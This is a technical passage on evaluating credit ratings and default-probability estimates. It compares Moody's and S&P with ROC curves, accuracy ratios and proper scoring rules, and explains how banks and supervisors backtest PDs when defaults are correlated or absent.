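Both agencies rated the same borrowers, so their average probabilities would be equal if both were calibrated. With the average rates in the last column, Moody's grades imply that 11.8 percent of borrowers will default, and S&P's imply 9.9 percent. With the long-run rates, the figures are 8.0 and 7.2 percent. At most one agency can be right about the average under either method, and the long-run rates were too low for both. Defaults were unusually common in 2001 and 2002, when 128 of the 209 occurred.

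The averages differ under the second method because Moody's was stricter. The agencies disagreed on the letter grade of 540 borrowers, and Moody's gave the lower grade to 359 of them. Its strictness also helps explain why the default rate was higher for S&P's ratings in every grade that had any defaults. If an agency moves the riskiest borrowers in a grade down to the next one, where they are safer than average, the default rate falls in both grades.

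The third method avoids the problem by allowing a BBB from S&P to mean something different from a Baa from Moody's. Both agencies are then calibrated by construction, because we take their probabilities from the outcomes they were supposed to forecast. The comparison can still show which agency sorted the borrowers better, but not whether anyone could have stated the right probabilities in 1998.

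### Sorting defaulters from survivors

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a grade of B or below. With Moody's grades, she turns away 162 of the 209 borrowers who later default (78 percent) and 215 of the 1,718 who don't (13 percent). With S&P's, she turns away 144 defaulters (69 percent) and 173 non-defaulters (10 percent). Moody's grades catch more defaulters but also wrongly flag more non-defaulters, so this cut-off alone doesn't show which agency is better.

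A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of survivors turned away at every cut-off grade. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse grade than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. The area is 0.5 for random grades and 1 for perfect ones.

Bankers often use the power curve instead, which has the share of all borrowers turned away on the horizontal axis. The accuracy ratio is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by what that area would be if every defaulter had a worse grade than every survivor. Let A be the area under the ROC curve and f the overall default rate. The area between the power curve and the diagonal is (1 − f)(A − ½), and with perfect grades it would be (1 − f)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

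accuracy ratio = 2A − 1.

The 2003 working paper wrongly says that the accuracy ratio and the area under the ROC curve are the same number. *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche, 2003) points out that they contain the same information, but their values differ. Krämer and Güttler's accuracy ratios are 0.833 for Moody's and 0.819 for S&P, equivalent to areas of 0.917 and 0.909. Güttler later quoted the accuracy ratios as areas, which made the agencies look worse at sorting borrowers in the earlier study than in his later one, where the areas were about 0.90.

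Moody's has the higher accuracy ratio, but its power curve is not above S&P's everywhere. If a lender turns away only the 21 borrowers S&P graded lowest, she avoids 17 defaults. If she instead turns away 21 borrowers chosen at random from those Moody's graded lowest, she avoids about 14. If she turns away 83 borrowers, she avoids 57 defaults using Moody's grades and about 44 using S&P's.

Krämer and Güttler also looked at defaulters and survivors separately. Moody's did better on the defaulters because it rated fewer of them above any given grade. For example, Moody's rated 15 of them Baa or better, while S&P rated 19 of them BBB or better. But S&P did better on the survivors, rating 1,352 of them BBB or better, compared with 1,326 for Moody's.

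This split is weak evidence that the agencies have different kinds of skill, because one agency being stricter could produce it by itself. In *On the ordering of probability forecasts*, Krämer (2002) shows that well-calibrated forecasters generally cannot be ranked by a test that requires one to do better on both groups.

### The refinement comparison

By the third method, neither agency is more refined than the other. This is the same finding as the crossing power curves. *Comparing Default Predictions in the Rating Industry for Different Sets of Obligors* (Krämer and Neumärker, 2016) cites a proof that, for calibrated forecasters of the same borrowers, comparing refinement is equivalent to comparing Lorenz curves. When the probabilities are the observed default rates, the Lorenz curves are the power curves read from the other end.

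A lender's costs show where each agency is ahead. Suppose again that a default costs her 100 and that she buys insurance when a grade's default rate is above her action threshold. The table gives her average cost per borrower, calculated from the numbers of borrowers and defaults in each grade.

| Action threshold | Moody's | S&P | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.250 | 0.249 | S&P |
| 1% | 0.675 | 0.707 | Moody's |
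| 5% | 2.299 | 2.429 | Moody's |
| 15% | 5.340 | 5.314 | S&P |
| 20% | 6.352 | 6.663 | Moody's |
| 36% | 9.439 | 9.295 | S&P |
| 50% | 10.042 | 10.509 | Moody's |
| 70% | 10.846 | 10.727 | S&P |

The lead switches between the agencies six times, largely because each agency sorts borrowers into only seven grades. An agency tends to do worst relative to the other when the lender's threshold is close to the default rate of one of its own grades. At a threshold of 36 percent, for example, insuring Moody's B borrowers makes almost no difference to her because their default rate is 35.7 percent, while insuring S&P's B borrowers, who default at a rate of 42.9 percent, saves her money.

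S&P's leads are also small. The largest, at a threshold of about 35.7 percent, is worth 3.4 defaults over the whole sample of 209. Moody's largest lead, at about 42.9 percent, is worth 13.4. It is quite possible that Moody's grades were better at every threshold in expectation and that the curves crossed by chance. (The 2003 and 2008 papers both misprint one entry in their refinement comparison as 9.977 instead of 9.877, which hides S&P's small lead near 15 percent. The conclusion is the same either way.)

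At low thresholds, a single default can change the result. A lender with a 1 percent threshold insures everyone below A. With S&P's grades, she leaves 864 borrowers uninsured and three of them default, compared with 826 and two with Moody's. Using S&P saves her 38 premiums of 1 each, but the extra default costs her 100.

If one of S&P's three A-rated defaulters had been rated BBB, the lender's average spending with S&P would fall from 0.707 to 0.656, below the 0.675 she spends with Moody's. S&P would overtake Moody's at every threshold from about 0.4 to 2.7 percent. The curves would still cross at higher thresholds, so neither agency would dominate. But because one changed rating could reverse the ranking, a lender who worries about risks of around 1 percent can't tell from the study which agency to use.

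### Three scores for Moody's and one for S&P

Moody's does better under the Brier and logarithmic scores whichever method we use to assign probabilities. It also does better under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which gives a forecaster who assigned probability p to what happened a score of p/√(p² + (1 − p)²). To show the logarithmic and spherical scores as penalties in the table, we changed the sign of the first and subtracted the second from 1.

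| Probabilities | Brier: Moody's | Brier: S&P | Logarithmic: Moody's | Logarithmic: S&P | Spherical: Moody's | Spherical: S&P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's long-run rates | 0.0684 | 0.0735 | 0.2185 | 0.2313 | 0.0764 | 0.0827 |
| Average sample rates | 0.0662 | 0.0689 | 0.2116 | 0.2191 | 0.0741 | 0.0774 |
| Agency's sample rates | 0.0660 | 0.0686 | 0.2109 | 0.2184 | 0.0737 | 0.0771 |

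These S&P scores count two surviving borrowers as C, but the papers list them elsewhere as B. With the first table's numbers, S&P's Brier score in the last row would be 0.0682, still worse than Moody's.

The default that changes the lender's choice at a 1 percent threshold barely affects the Brier score. If S&P had rated that borrower BBB instead of A, its score would have been about 0.00003 lower, roughly a hundredth of Moody's lead. The Brier result is more robust, but we learn little from it about the safest borrowers, because nearly nine tenths of Moody's score comes from borrowers rated Ba or below.

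Since the agencies' curves cross, some strictly proper rule must favour S&P. Krämer and Güttler explain this by writing a calibrated forecaster's score as the average of a convex function of her probabilities, and they give p(1 − p) as that function for the Brier score. But p(1 − p) is concave, as the expected penalty under a proper rule must be. The convex version applies to rewards, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, so the argument works once the sign is corrected.

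The rule they found is an asymmetric version of the logarithmic score. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the usual rules give a calibrated forecaster her worst expected score when she says 50 percent. He wanted a better measure of skill, and scores that were easier to compare between situations with different base rates. His rule moves the worst point to a benchmark probability c. If q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and q_c is the probability the benchmark gave to it, her reward is

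(ln q − ln q_c) / k,

where k is −ln(1 − c) if her forecast is at or below c, and −ln c if it is above. Someone who always says c scores 0 and someone who is always certain and right scores 1.

Krämer and Güttler set c to 0.1 percent and used each agency's sample rates. In the 2003 paper, S&P wins by 0.2457 to 0.2446, with higher scores being better. (The 2008 version gives S&P 0.2456.)

With this benchmark, k is about 0.001 for forecasts below 0.1 percent and 6.9 for forecasts above it. The rule therefore weights thresholds below 0.1 percent, relative to higher ones, about 6,900 times as heavily as the ordinary logarithmic score does. It is still strictly proper, but it mostly reflects the interests of people who would pay to avoid a risk of less than one in a thousand.

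### What S&P's win depends on

An agency gets a full point for a surviving borrower if it gave that borrower a zero probability of default, but slightly less than zero if it rated the borrower A. S&P had 325 borrowers in the two top grades and Moody's had 321, and none of them defaulted, so S&P gets four more points from these grades. Moody's gets 1.8 more points from the other grades, so S&P is 2.2 points ahead overall. Dividing that by the 1,927 borrowers gives S&P's lead of 0.0011.

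If S&P had rated three of its AA borrowers A instead, Moody's would have won.

The zeros are also hard to defend as forecasts. S&P's long-run rates imply an average of half a default among its 325 top-rated borrowers, and a 61 percent chance of none if defaults are independent. Seeing no defaults was therefore more likely than not, even with probabilities above zero. With both agencies' long-run rates, Moody's wins under the same rule, 0.090 to 0.084.

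The result also depends on c. With the sample rates unchanged, S&P wins only if c is below about 0.4 percent. Winkler wanted to measure skill, which suggests setting the benchmark c to something like the base rate. If c is 10.8 percent, Moody's wins by 0.539 to 0.519.

Krämer and Güttler are right that two proper rules can rank the agencies differently on these data. But the ranking that favors S&P required an extreme benchmark and probabilities of exactly zero, and three borrowers could overturn it, so it gives investors little reason to prefer S&P. The reversal is much weaker than the one in Merkle and Steyvers's data, where changing the rule nearly erased the crowd average's advantage.

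### Is Moody's lead more than luck?

Krämer and Güttler tested the difference between the accuracy ratios with a method from Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the agencies were equally good, was 0.087 or 0.076, depending on the variance estimate. Both are above the usual 5 percent threshold. *Testing rating accuracy* (2003), which describes the method, suggests that about 50 defaults are enough for the test's approximations to hold, and this sample has 209.

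The test for the Brier scores gave a very different result, with a Z value of 3.78 in the 2003 paper and 3.80 in the revision. Values above 1.96 normally count as significant. If the test's assumptions held, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 studies.

But the test assumes that borrowers default independently. A recession pushes many firms towards default at once, so 209 defaults provide less evidence than 209 unrelated events would. Z would fall to 1.96 if this dependence made the variance of the difference 3.7 times as large as the test assumes. The 1,927 borrowers would then provide as much evidence as about 520 independent ones. Krämer and Güttler did not estimate the dependence, so we don't know whether the difference would still be significant after accounting for it. They concluded that there did not seem to be significant differences between the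 agencies.

The recession may have contributed to Moody's lead under the long-run rates. Moody's average default probability was 8.0 percent and Standard & Poor's was 7.2 percent, both well below the actual default rate of 10.8 percent, so the unusually high number of defaults helped Moody's. Its Brier lead is 0.0051 with these rates but only 0.0026 with each agency's sample rates, which remove the difference in average level. However, the sample rates come from the same outcomes the test uses, although the test treats them as fixed in advance.

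Güttler's 2004 study suggests how much the result depends on the period. He took year-end ratings for 1999 to 2002 and looked at defaults over the following year. His sample has 11,428 ratings, and many firms appear more than once. He reports 350 defaults, though his yearly figures add up to 324. The logarithmic scores are again shown as penalties.

| Year of defaults | Default rate | Brier: Moody's | Brier: S&P | Logarithmic: Moody's | Logarithmic: S&P |
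|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.93% | 0.0254 | 0.0248 | 0.0950 | 0.0946 |
| 2001 | 3.83% | 0.0316 | 0.0310 | 0.1161 | 0.1134 |
| 2002 | 3.03% | 0.0258 | 0.0269 | 0.0993 | 0.1030 |
| 2003 | 1.56% | 0.0164 | 0.0180 | 0.0645 | 0.0685 |
| All | | 0.0248 | 0.0252 | 0.0937 | 0.0949 |

S&P was ahead on both scores in the first two years, and Moody's was ahead in the last two. Over all four years, Moody's was slightly ahead on both scores, as well as on the spherical score and the area under the ROC curve. Only the difference in the spherical score was significant, and only at the 10 percent level. When Güttler adjusted the grades for reviews that the agencies had already announced, S&P's lead in 2001 became significant at that level on all four measures.

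Güttler considered whether Moody's did well only because it gave lower grades at a time of many defaults. He pointed out that its best year was 2003, when defaults were least common. This is a reasonable reply, but one year is weak evidence. His significance levels have the same weakness as the earlier Z value, because he calculated them by repeatedly drawing borrowers at random from the sample, which treats borrowers as independent. He also reported 80 differences between the agencies, counting every measure, period and robustness check, so some would probably look significant by chance.

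### Later studies with different borrowers

Krämer and Neumärker used many more ratings, but lost the advantage of comparing the agencies on the same borrowers. They took ten-year default rates from the agencies' own records. About 15.4 percent of Moody's borrowers defaulted, compared with 12.7 percent of S&P's. The table shows the results, with the logarithmic and spherical scores again converted to penalties. Higher skill scores are better.

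| Measure | Moody's | S&P | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0950 | 0.0948 | S&P |
| Logarithmic | 0.3039 | 0.3095 | Moody's |
| Spherical | 0.1065 | 0.1047 | S&P |
| Brier skill | 0.272 | 0.147 | Moody's |
| Logarithmic skill | 0.294 | 0.189 | Moody's |
| Spherical skill | 0.241 | 0.114 | Moody's |

The first three rows are not a fair comparison because the two sets of borrowers have different base rates. A skill score tries to correct for this by measuring how much of the gap a forecaster closes between the score for always stating the base rate and a perfect score. Moody's Brier skill of 0.272 means it closes 27 percent of that gap.

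Krämer and Neumärker also extend the refinement order to different sets of borrowers. They prove that a calibrated forecaster has skill scores at least as good as a rival's under all three rules if her Lorenz curve is at least as far from the diagonal everywhere and her borrowers' default rate is at least as high, but no more than 50 percent. Moody's met both conditions.

It doesn't follow that Moody's would do better on the same borrowers. Skill scores adjust for the base rate but not for how easy the borrowers are to tell apart. About 15 percent of Moody's borrowers were in the top two grades and 5.5 percent were in the lowest, compared with 8 and 2.6 percent of S&P's. Moody's may have had more borrowers who were obviously safe or obviously in trouble. Lingo and Winkler, in *Discriminatory power*, make a similar point about the accuracy ratio and the area under the ROC curve, which both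 depend on the mix of borrowers. (This is Gerhard Winkler, not the author of the asymmetric score.)

Krämer and Posch (2015), in *Partial orderings of default predictions*, compared 5,333 firms rated by Moody's since 1971 with 6,505 rated by S&P since 1981. They used each firm's first rating and whether it defaulted within ten years. Neither agency did better at every grade, either on defaulters or on survivors, but Moody's ROC curve was above S&P's everywhere. The areas under the curves, calculated from the published default rates, are about 0.86 for Moody's and 0.80 for S&P.

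The paper is inconsistent about the power curves. Its abstract says they do not rank the agencies, but its text and graphs show Moody's ahead for both defaulters and survivors. It also proves that, when the borrowers differ, being ahead on both curves guarantees a higher ROC curve, but the reverse is not true. The journal version, *On assessing the relative performance of default predictions* (Krämer, 2017), resolves the contradiction by stating that Moody's dominates on both the power and ROC curves.

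This result warrants caution. The 2015 paper reports 1,938 defaults among Moody's 5,333 firms, which is 36 percent, but gives their default rate as 15.4 percent. S&P's figures have a similar discrepancy. The agencies' records also start ten years apart, and the firms differ, so the higher curve could reflect which firms Moody's rated and when.

Regulators and companies still rely on this kind of comparison. In 2016 guidelines quoted by Krämer, the European Securities and Markets Authority says it typically expects agencies to use a power curve or an ROC curve to show that their methods separate good borrowers from bad. Credit Benchmark's *Discriminatory Power of Consensus Ratings* compares the company's own ratings with S&P's over one to seven years using the Gini ratio, another name for the accuracy ratio. Credit Benchmark has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent comparison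 would be more convincing.

These curves depend only on the order in which an agency ranks borrowers. If the agency halved every probability of default, its ROC curve would not change. But banks need the probabilities themselves to decide how much capital to hold against their loans, and a bank that halved them would hold too little.

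## Testing default probabilities when defaults cluster or never occur

Regulators let many banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default (PD) to calculate how much capital they need. Supervisors backtest these estimates, comparing them with the defaults that followed, to catch any that are too low.

### The binomial test

Suppose a bank puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade and gives each a PD of 1 percent. The supervisor expects about 10 defaults and wants to know how many more could be bad luck. If borrowers default independently, the chance of exactly k defaults among n borrowers is

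(n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The supervisor chooses a cut-off that the number of defaults would reach less than 1 percent of the time if the PD were correct. Here, the chance of 18 or more defaults is slightly above 1 percent and the chance of 19 or more is below it, so the bank passes with 18 defaults and fails with 19. The same cut-off appears in the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a working paper by experts from the body that sets international banking standards. The quick approximation np + 2.33√(np(1 − p)) puts the cut-off at 17.3.

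Even when its assumptions hold, the test misses many errors. If the true rate is 2 percent, twice what the bank says, the bank still passes about 38 percent of the time. The test is also one-sided, so a bank that gives these borrowers a PD of 5 percent will almost certainly pass, although a proper scoring rule would penalise it for overstating the risk. Supervisors accept this because they mainly worry about banks that understate risk.

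### Defaults that come together

The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because a recession makes many borrowers default in the same year. The standard way to allow for this is the one-factor model, which also underlies the international capital rules. Each borrower's fortunes over the year are a weighted sum of a factor X that everyone shares, such as the state of the economy, and a factor ξᵢ of the borrower's own. Both have a standard normal distribution. Borrower i defaults if

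√ρ X + √(1 − ρ) ξᵢ ≤ t, with t = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The asset correlation ρ is the share of the variance in each borrower's fortunes that comes from the common factor. Once X has taken a value x, borrowers default independently, each with probability

Φ((t − √ρ x) / √(1 − ρ)).

If the PD is 1 percent and the asset correlation is 0.12, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for corporate loans, only 0.66 percent of borrowers default in a median year, when x is 0. In a year so bad that only one in a hundred is worse, x is −2.33 and the default rate is 5.25 percent. The cut-off for 1,000 borrowers is therefore about 53 defaults, or about 55 after allowing for chance variation among individual borrowers.

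With a cut-off of 55, a bank whose true default rate is 2 percent passes the test about 94 percent of the time. It would have an even chance of failing only if its true rate were between 6 and 7 percent. But if the cut-off stayed at 19, a bank with a correct PD of 1 percent would fail the test in about 15 percent of years.

A few good years are also weak evidence that a PD is high enough. In this model, the default rate is below its long-run average in about two years out of three. If the true average is 2 percent, a grade with many borrowers has a default rate below 1 percent in about 35 percent of years.

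### How much one year is worth

Correlation reduces the amount of information in a record, and the effective sample size measures by how much. It is the number of independent borrowers whose default rate would vary as much as the actual one does. If r is the correlation between the default outcomes of any two borrowers, the variance of the default rate is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r],

so n borrowers are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

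The asset correlation ρ relates two borrowers' asset values, which can both be low without either borrower defaulting. The default correlation r relates the yes-or-no outcomes of whether each borrower defaults, and it is much smaller than ρ when defaults are rare. With a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 0.12, r is only about 0.012, but that still makes two given borrowers about twice as likely to default together as they would be if they were independent.

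The table uses the working paper's cut-offs and default correlations for 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1 percent. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Asset correlation | Default correlation | Fails at (defaults) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0041 | 35 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 0.0094 | 49 | 96 |
| 0.15 | 0.0160 | 63 | 59 |
| 0.20 | 0.0241 | 77 | 40 |

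Adding borrowers in the same year soon stops helping much. At an asset correlation of 0.12, 1,000 borrowers provide as much information as about 78 independent ones, and 10,000 provide as much as about 83. The limit is 1/r, or about 84. Adding years helps much more. Five unrelated years with 1,000 borrowers each provide as much information as about 390 independent borrowers, compared with 83 for 5,000 borrowers in a single year. The gain is smaller in practice because recessions can last more than a year, which makes real years somewhat related.

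The effective sample size matches only the variance of the default rate, so it can mislead if treated as an actual number of independent borrowers. The chance of no defaults is 46 percent among 78 independent borrowers with a PD of 1 percent, but about 6 percent among the 1,000 correlated borrowers. The full model is needed to calculate test cut-offs and to assess records without defaults.

The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters. Suppose one bank gives a large group of borrowers a PD of 1 percent, another gives the same group 2 percent, and one of them is right. If defaults were independent, a year of data on 1,000 borrowers would typically favour the right bank by more than 20 to 1. With an asset correlation of 0.12, the typical ratio would be only about 1.4 to 1, even with an unlimited number of borrowers. The default rate would then point to the right bank 65 percent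 of the time after one year and 89 percent of the time after ten unrelated years.

These figures are about the general level of the PDs. A recession does less to obscure which bank ranks borrowers better, because it raises risk for good and bad borrowers alike. This is one reason ranking measures such as the accuracy ratio are easier to test than calibration.

### Traffic lights

One response to weak evidence is to avoid a simple pass or fail. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, proposed two cut-offs based on the one-factor model. A correct PD would produce a yellow or red light at most 5 percent of the time, and a red light at most 0.1 percent of the time. Green means that the defaults do not clearly contradict the PD. Yellow means that they are hard to reconcile with it but could still be bad luck. Red means that the PD is almost certainly wrong. These are his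 limits for 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1 percent:

| Asset correlation | Yellow above | Red above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 39 | 148 |

At the highest correlation, 14 percent of the borrowers could default in a year without turning the light red. That limit is uncertain because it is an approximation, and Tasche's other approximation gives 118 defaults. He thought a correlation of 0.05 was appropriate for Germany and 0.20 might be too cautious, and he suggested leaving the choice to national supervisors. Whether 60 defaults produce a red or a yellow light can therefore depend on the correlation the supervisor assumes.

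Tasche's test uses one year of data. The Basel working paper, whose chapter on PDs he also wrote, compares two tests that use several years. The "normal test" adds up the yearly gaps between the default rate and the PD, then divides the total by an estimate of how much it should vary. It treats each year's default rate as one observation, so it doesn't require borrowers within a year to be independent.

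The other is a traffic-light test by Blochwitz, Hohl and Wehn. It gives each year one of four colours. If defaults were independent, a correct PD would produce these colours with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The test rejects the PD if too many years get bad colours.

The chapter simulates both tests on five years of data with 1,000 borrowers a year. In one set of simulations, the PDs ranged from 1 to 6 percent and were all half a percentage point too low. At an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent, both tests missed the error about 37 percent of the time when defaults were independent. When asset correlations were between 0.05 and 0.09 and the years were mildly correlated, the normal test missed it 86 percent of the time and the traffic-light test missed it 76 percent of the time.

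The traffic lights did better partly because they raised more alarms, both correct and false. With the same correlations and correct PDs, they gave false alarms 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for the normal test. The chapter says the normal test tends to produce fewer false alarms than intended, but in the chapter's own simulations the test's false alarm rate exceeded the 5 percent target in six of eight scenarios.

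It concludes that tests that assume defaults are independent often reject sound rating systems, while tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. Tasche saw no prospect of a really powerful test because there is too little data. Supervisors can backtest models of market losses on about 250 trading days a year, while ten yearly default rates count as a long series for loans.

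The working paper therefore recommends using the binomial test as an early warning and supplementing statistical tests with qualitative checks and benchmarking. Benchmarking compares a bank's PDs with those from another source, such as a rating agency or another bank. It can reveal disagreements before any defaults occur, but not which source is right.

Under realistic correlations, a binomial test designed to reject a correct PD once in a thousand times would wrongly reject it up to 20 percent of the time, or up to 200 times as often as intended. The working paper puts this rate at 80 percent or more, but the formula behind that figure gives the chance that a correct PD passes the test.

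### Results for European banks, 2017 to 2024

*Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a large part of the EU's banking system. It came out in April as a European Banking Authority staff paper, and its views are the authors' own. EU law already requires banks to validate their models regularly, and banks must also publish some comparisons of PDs with default rates. But most backtests cover one model at one bank, and supervisors rarely disclose the results.

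The data cover loans to small and medium-sized companies by 45 banks. Each of the 2,250 observations is one rating grade at one bank in one year, with 3,670 borrowers on average. Banks map their own grades onto a common scale, so a single grade on that scale can combine several models. The figures for 2017 to 2020 come from an older data collection, and reporting errors were more common in the earlier years.

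Overall, the PDs look cautious. The average PD, weighted by loan size, was between 1.2 and 1.9 times the default rate in every year. But at some banks default rates exceeded the PDs, and a cautious bank's capital can't cover another bank's losses. Regulatory PDs are also meant to be long-run averages, so even a correct one will be lower than the default rate in a bad year.

#### The binomial results

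With an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 301 of the 2,250 grades failed the binomial test. These grades contained 16.7 percent of the banks' exposure (roughly, the amount lent). One bank's grade of 9,493 borrowers failed narrowly, with a PD of 1.54 percent and a default rate of 1.75 percent. With about four fewer defaults, it would have passed, and the share of exposure in failing grades that year would have been 13.5 percent instead of 17.2 percent.

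Because the test treats large and small errors alike, Casellina and colleagues also estimated how capital ratios would change if banks raised each failing PD just enough to pass. The banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio, which compares their highest-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, would fall by 0.103 percentage points from 15.7 percent. That drop is small for the system as a whole, but in the worst case a single bank's ratio would have fallen by more than 3 percentage points in one year.

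Repeated test failures are more informative than any single one. At one bank, grades containing more than half of its exposure failed in every year from 2018 to 2024. A supervisor would have good reason to investigate that bank, even though no single year's result is conclusive.

#### Correcting for correlation

The paper's corrected test allows for correlation between borrowers and between years. It uses the one-factor model, but the common factor now carries over from one year to the next:

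yₜ = ψyₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is a new standard normal shock each year and ψ measures persistence. A bad year is then likely to follow another bad year. The test sets its cut-off so that a correct PD fails 5 percent of the time under this model.

To check the correction, Casellina and colleagues simulated a million default counts for each combination of settings. With an asset correlation of 0.05 and no persistence, the ordinary binomial test rejected a correct PD of 5 percent in 21.9 percent of cases with 500 borrowers and in 36.8 percent with 10,000. False alarms were more frequent with more borrowers because the cut-off moved closer to the PD while the uncertainty from the common factor remained. Correcting only for asset correlation gave false-alarm rates of up to 11.9 percent when persistence was 0.8. The full correction kept the rate close to 5 percent.

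These simulations are a limited check because they generate the data from the same model as the test and assume the supervisor knows both correlations. They also cover only correct PDs, so they don't show how often the corrected test misses a PD that is too low.

There is a further reason to be careful with the correction for persistence. In most versions of the model, the common factor always has a variance of 1, and persistence doesn't change how much the default rate can vary in a single year. In this version, persistence increases the factor's variance to 1/(1 − ψ²). For a one-year test, this has the same effect as raising the asset correlation to

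ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − ψ²)).

An asset correlation of 0.05 with persistence of 0.8 is therefore equivalent to an asset correlation of 0.128 without persistence. Casellina and colleagues acknowledge they chose this version to widen the range of default rates and don't claim it is more realistic. The table shows how the results depend on the assumptions.

| Asset correlation | Persistence | Equivalent asset correlation | Failing grades | Share of exposure |
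|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 301 | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 240 | 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.059 | 127 | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.117 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 83 | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.236 | 64 | 2.9% |

The fourth and fifth rows give almost the same results because their equivalent correlations are almost the same. The paper calls the last two rows more realistic, citing earlier research that puts asset correlations between 0.05 and 0.10 and persistence around 0.8. But persistence in the banks' own data was only about 0.4, although eight years are too few to measure it well. With persistence of 0.4 and an asset correlation of 0.05, 5.5 percent of exposure is in failing grades. The binomial test seems to greatly overstate the problem, but the size of the remaining problem depends on correlations that can't be determined from the data.

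The grades that still fail after the correction fit the Basel working paper's prediction that such tests catch only gross errors. With an asset correlation of 0.05 and persistence of 0.8, the failing grades in 2023 had an average PD of 1.6 percent and an average default rate of 7.8 percent. In 2024, no grade failed, although grades holding 12.1 percent of exposure failed the binomial test. Some PDs may still have been too low, because a bank could set its PDs at half the true rate and usually pass.

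#### Using all eight years

The paper also applies a test that Blümke proposed in 2012. The test uses the second-highest default rate in a grade's history, so the result doesn't depend on a single exceptional year. For a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 0.05, the grade fails if its second-highest rate in eight years is above 2.27 percent. With fifteen years the limit is 2.66 percent, since a longer history is more likely to include two bad years.

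Grades containing 16.1 percent of exposure failed this test. These grades had relatively low PDs, so the test may be detecting errors that one-year tests miss. But the 16.1 percent figure is probably too high, for two reasons. First, the test assumes that years are independent. In simulations with persistence of 0.4, it gave false alarms 11 to 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Second, its limits don't allow for chance variation within a grade. A quarter of the grades had 260 borrowers or fewer, and one default in a grade that size raises the default rate by at least 0.38 percentage points.

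### When nobody defaults

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or large banks, go for years without a default. This record can't show that an assigned default probability is too low, and an estimate based on the observed default rate would be zero. It is more useful to ask how high the true default probability could be.

Suppose none of 800 borrowers defaults in a year. If they are independent and each has a PD of p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

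1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37 percent.

A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 0.375 percent here. A higher PD is possible, but it would make a year without defaults quite surprising.

#### The most prudent estimate

A bank usually needs a separate PD for each grade. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005), Pluto and Tasche suggest a method that assumes only that the bank has put the grades in the right order. In their example, 100 of the 800 borrowers are in grade A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C.

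The PD for grade A can't be higher than the PDs for B and C, so the worst case for A is that all three grades are equally risky. All 800 borrowers then count as evidence about A, and its upper bound is 0.37 percent. The worst case for B is that B and C are equally risky. A's borrowers no longer count because they may be safer, and the other 700 give a bound of 0.43 percent. The bound for C uses only its own 300 borrowers and is 0.99 percent. Each grade gets a PD above zero, and the PDs still rise from A to C.

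For correlated defaults, Pluto and Tasche replace (1 − p)ⁿ with its average over all values of the common factor. The table gives their 95 percent bounds.

| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, independent defaults | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| One year, asset correlation 0.12 | 1.31% | 1.45% | 2.78% |
| Five years, asset correlation 0.12 | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.37% |

Correlation multiplies the bound for A by about three and a half, because a year without defaults may just have been a good year for all borrowers. Four more years without defaults reduce this higher bound to about an eighth of its one-year value. The five-year figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between the common factors of neighbouring years. Pluto and Tasche chose this value so that years far apart would be almost unrelated.

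Here too, extra years help much more than extra borrowers. Five years with 800 borrowers give as many chances to observe a default as one year with 4,000, but the bound is 0.16 percent after the five years and about 0.38 percent after the single year.

An awkward feature of the method is that its bounds depend heavily on the confidence level. For grade A with correlated defaults in one year, the bound is 0.15 percent at 50 percent confidence and 5.29 percent at 99.9 percent. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels but leave the choice to judgement.

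A few defaults also raise the bounds substantially. If two borrowers in B and one in C default, the one-year bound for A rises from 1.31 to 3.42 percent, even though nobody in A defaults and the portfolio's default rate is 0.375 percent. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling down the grades' default probabilities so that their average equals the upper bound for the whole portfolio.

An upper bound also differs from a forecast. It may be a sensible basis for capital, but a forecaster who reported it instead of her own probability would expect a worse score under any strictly proper rule. Pluto and Tasche doubt that their bounds would add much to backtesting, because banks' own estimates for such portfolios are normally well below the bounds.

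#### Adding prior beliefs

A Bayesian combines the record with a prior, which is a distribution that describes what she believed about the PD beforehand. A convenient choice for independent defaults is the beta distribution with parameters a and b. It works as if she had already seen a defaults among a + b borrowers. After D defaults among n further borrowers, her estimate is

(a + D) / (a + b + n).

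With 800 borrowers and no defaults, the answer depends strongly on the prior.

| Prior | a, b | Estimate | 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every PD equally likely | 1, 1 | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.24% |
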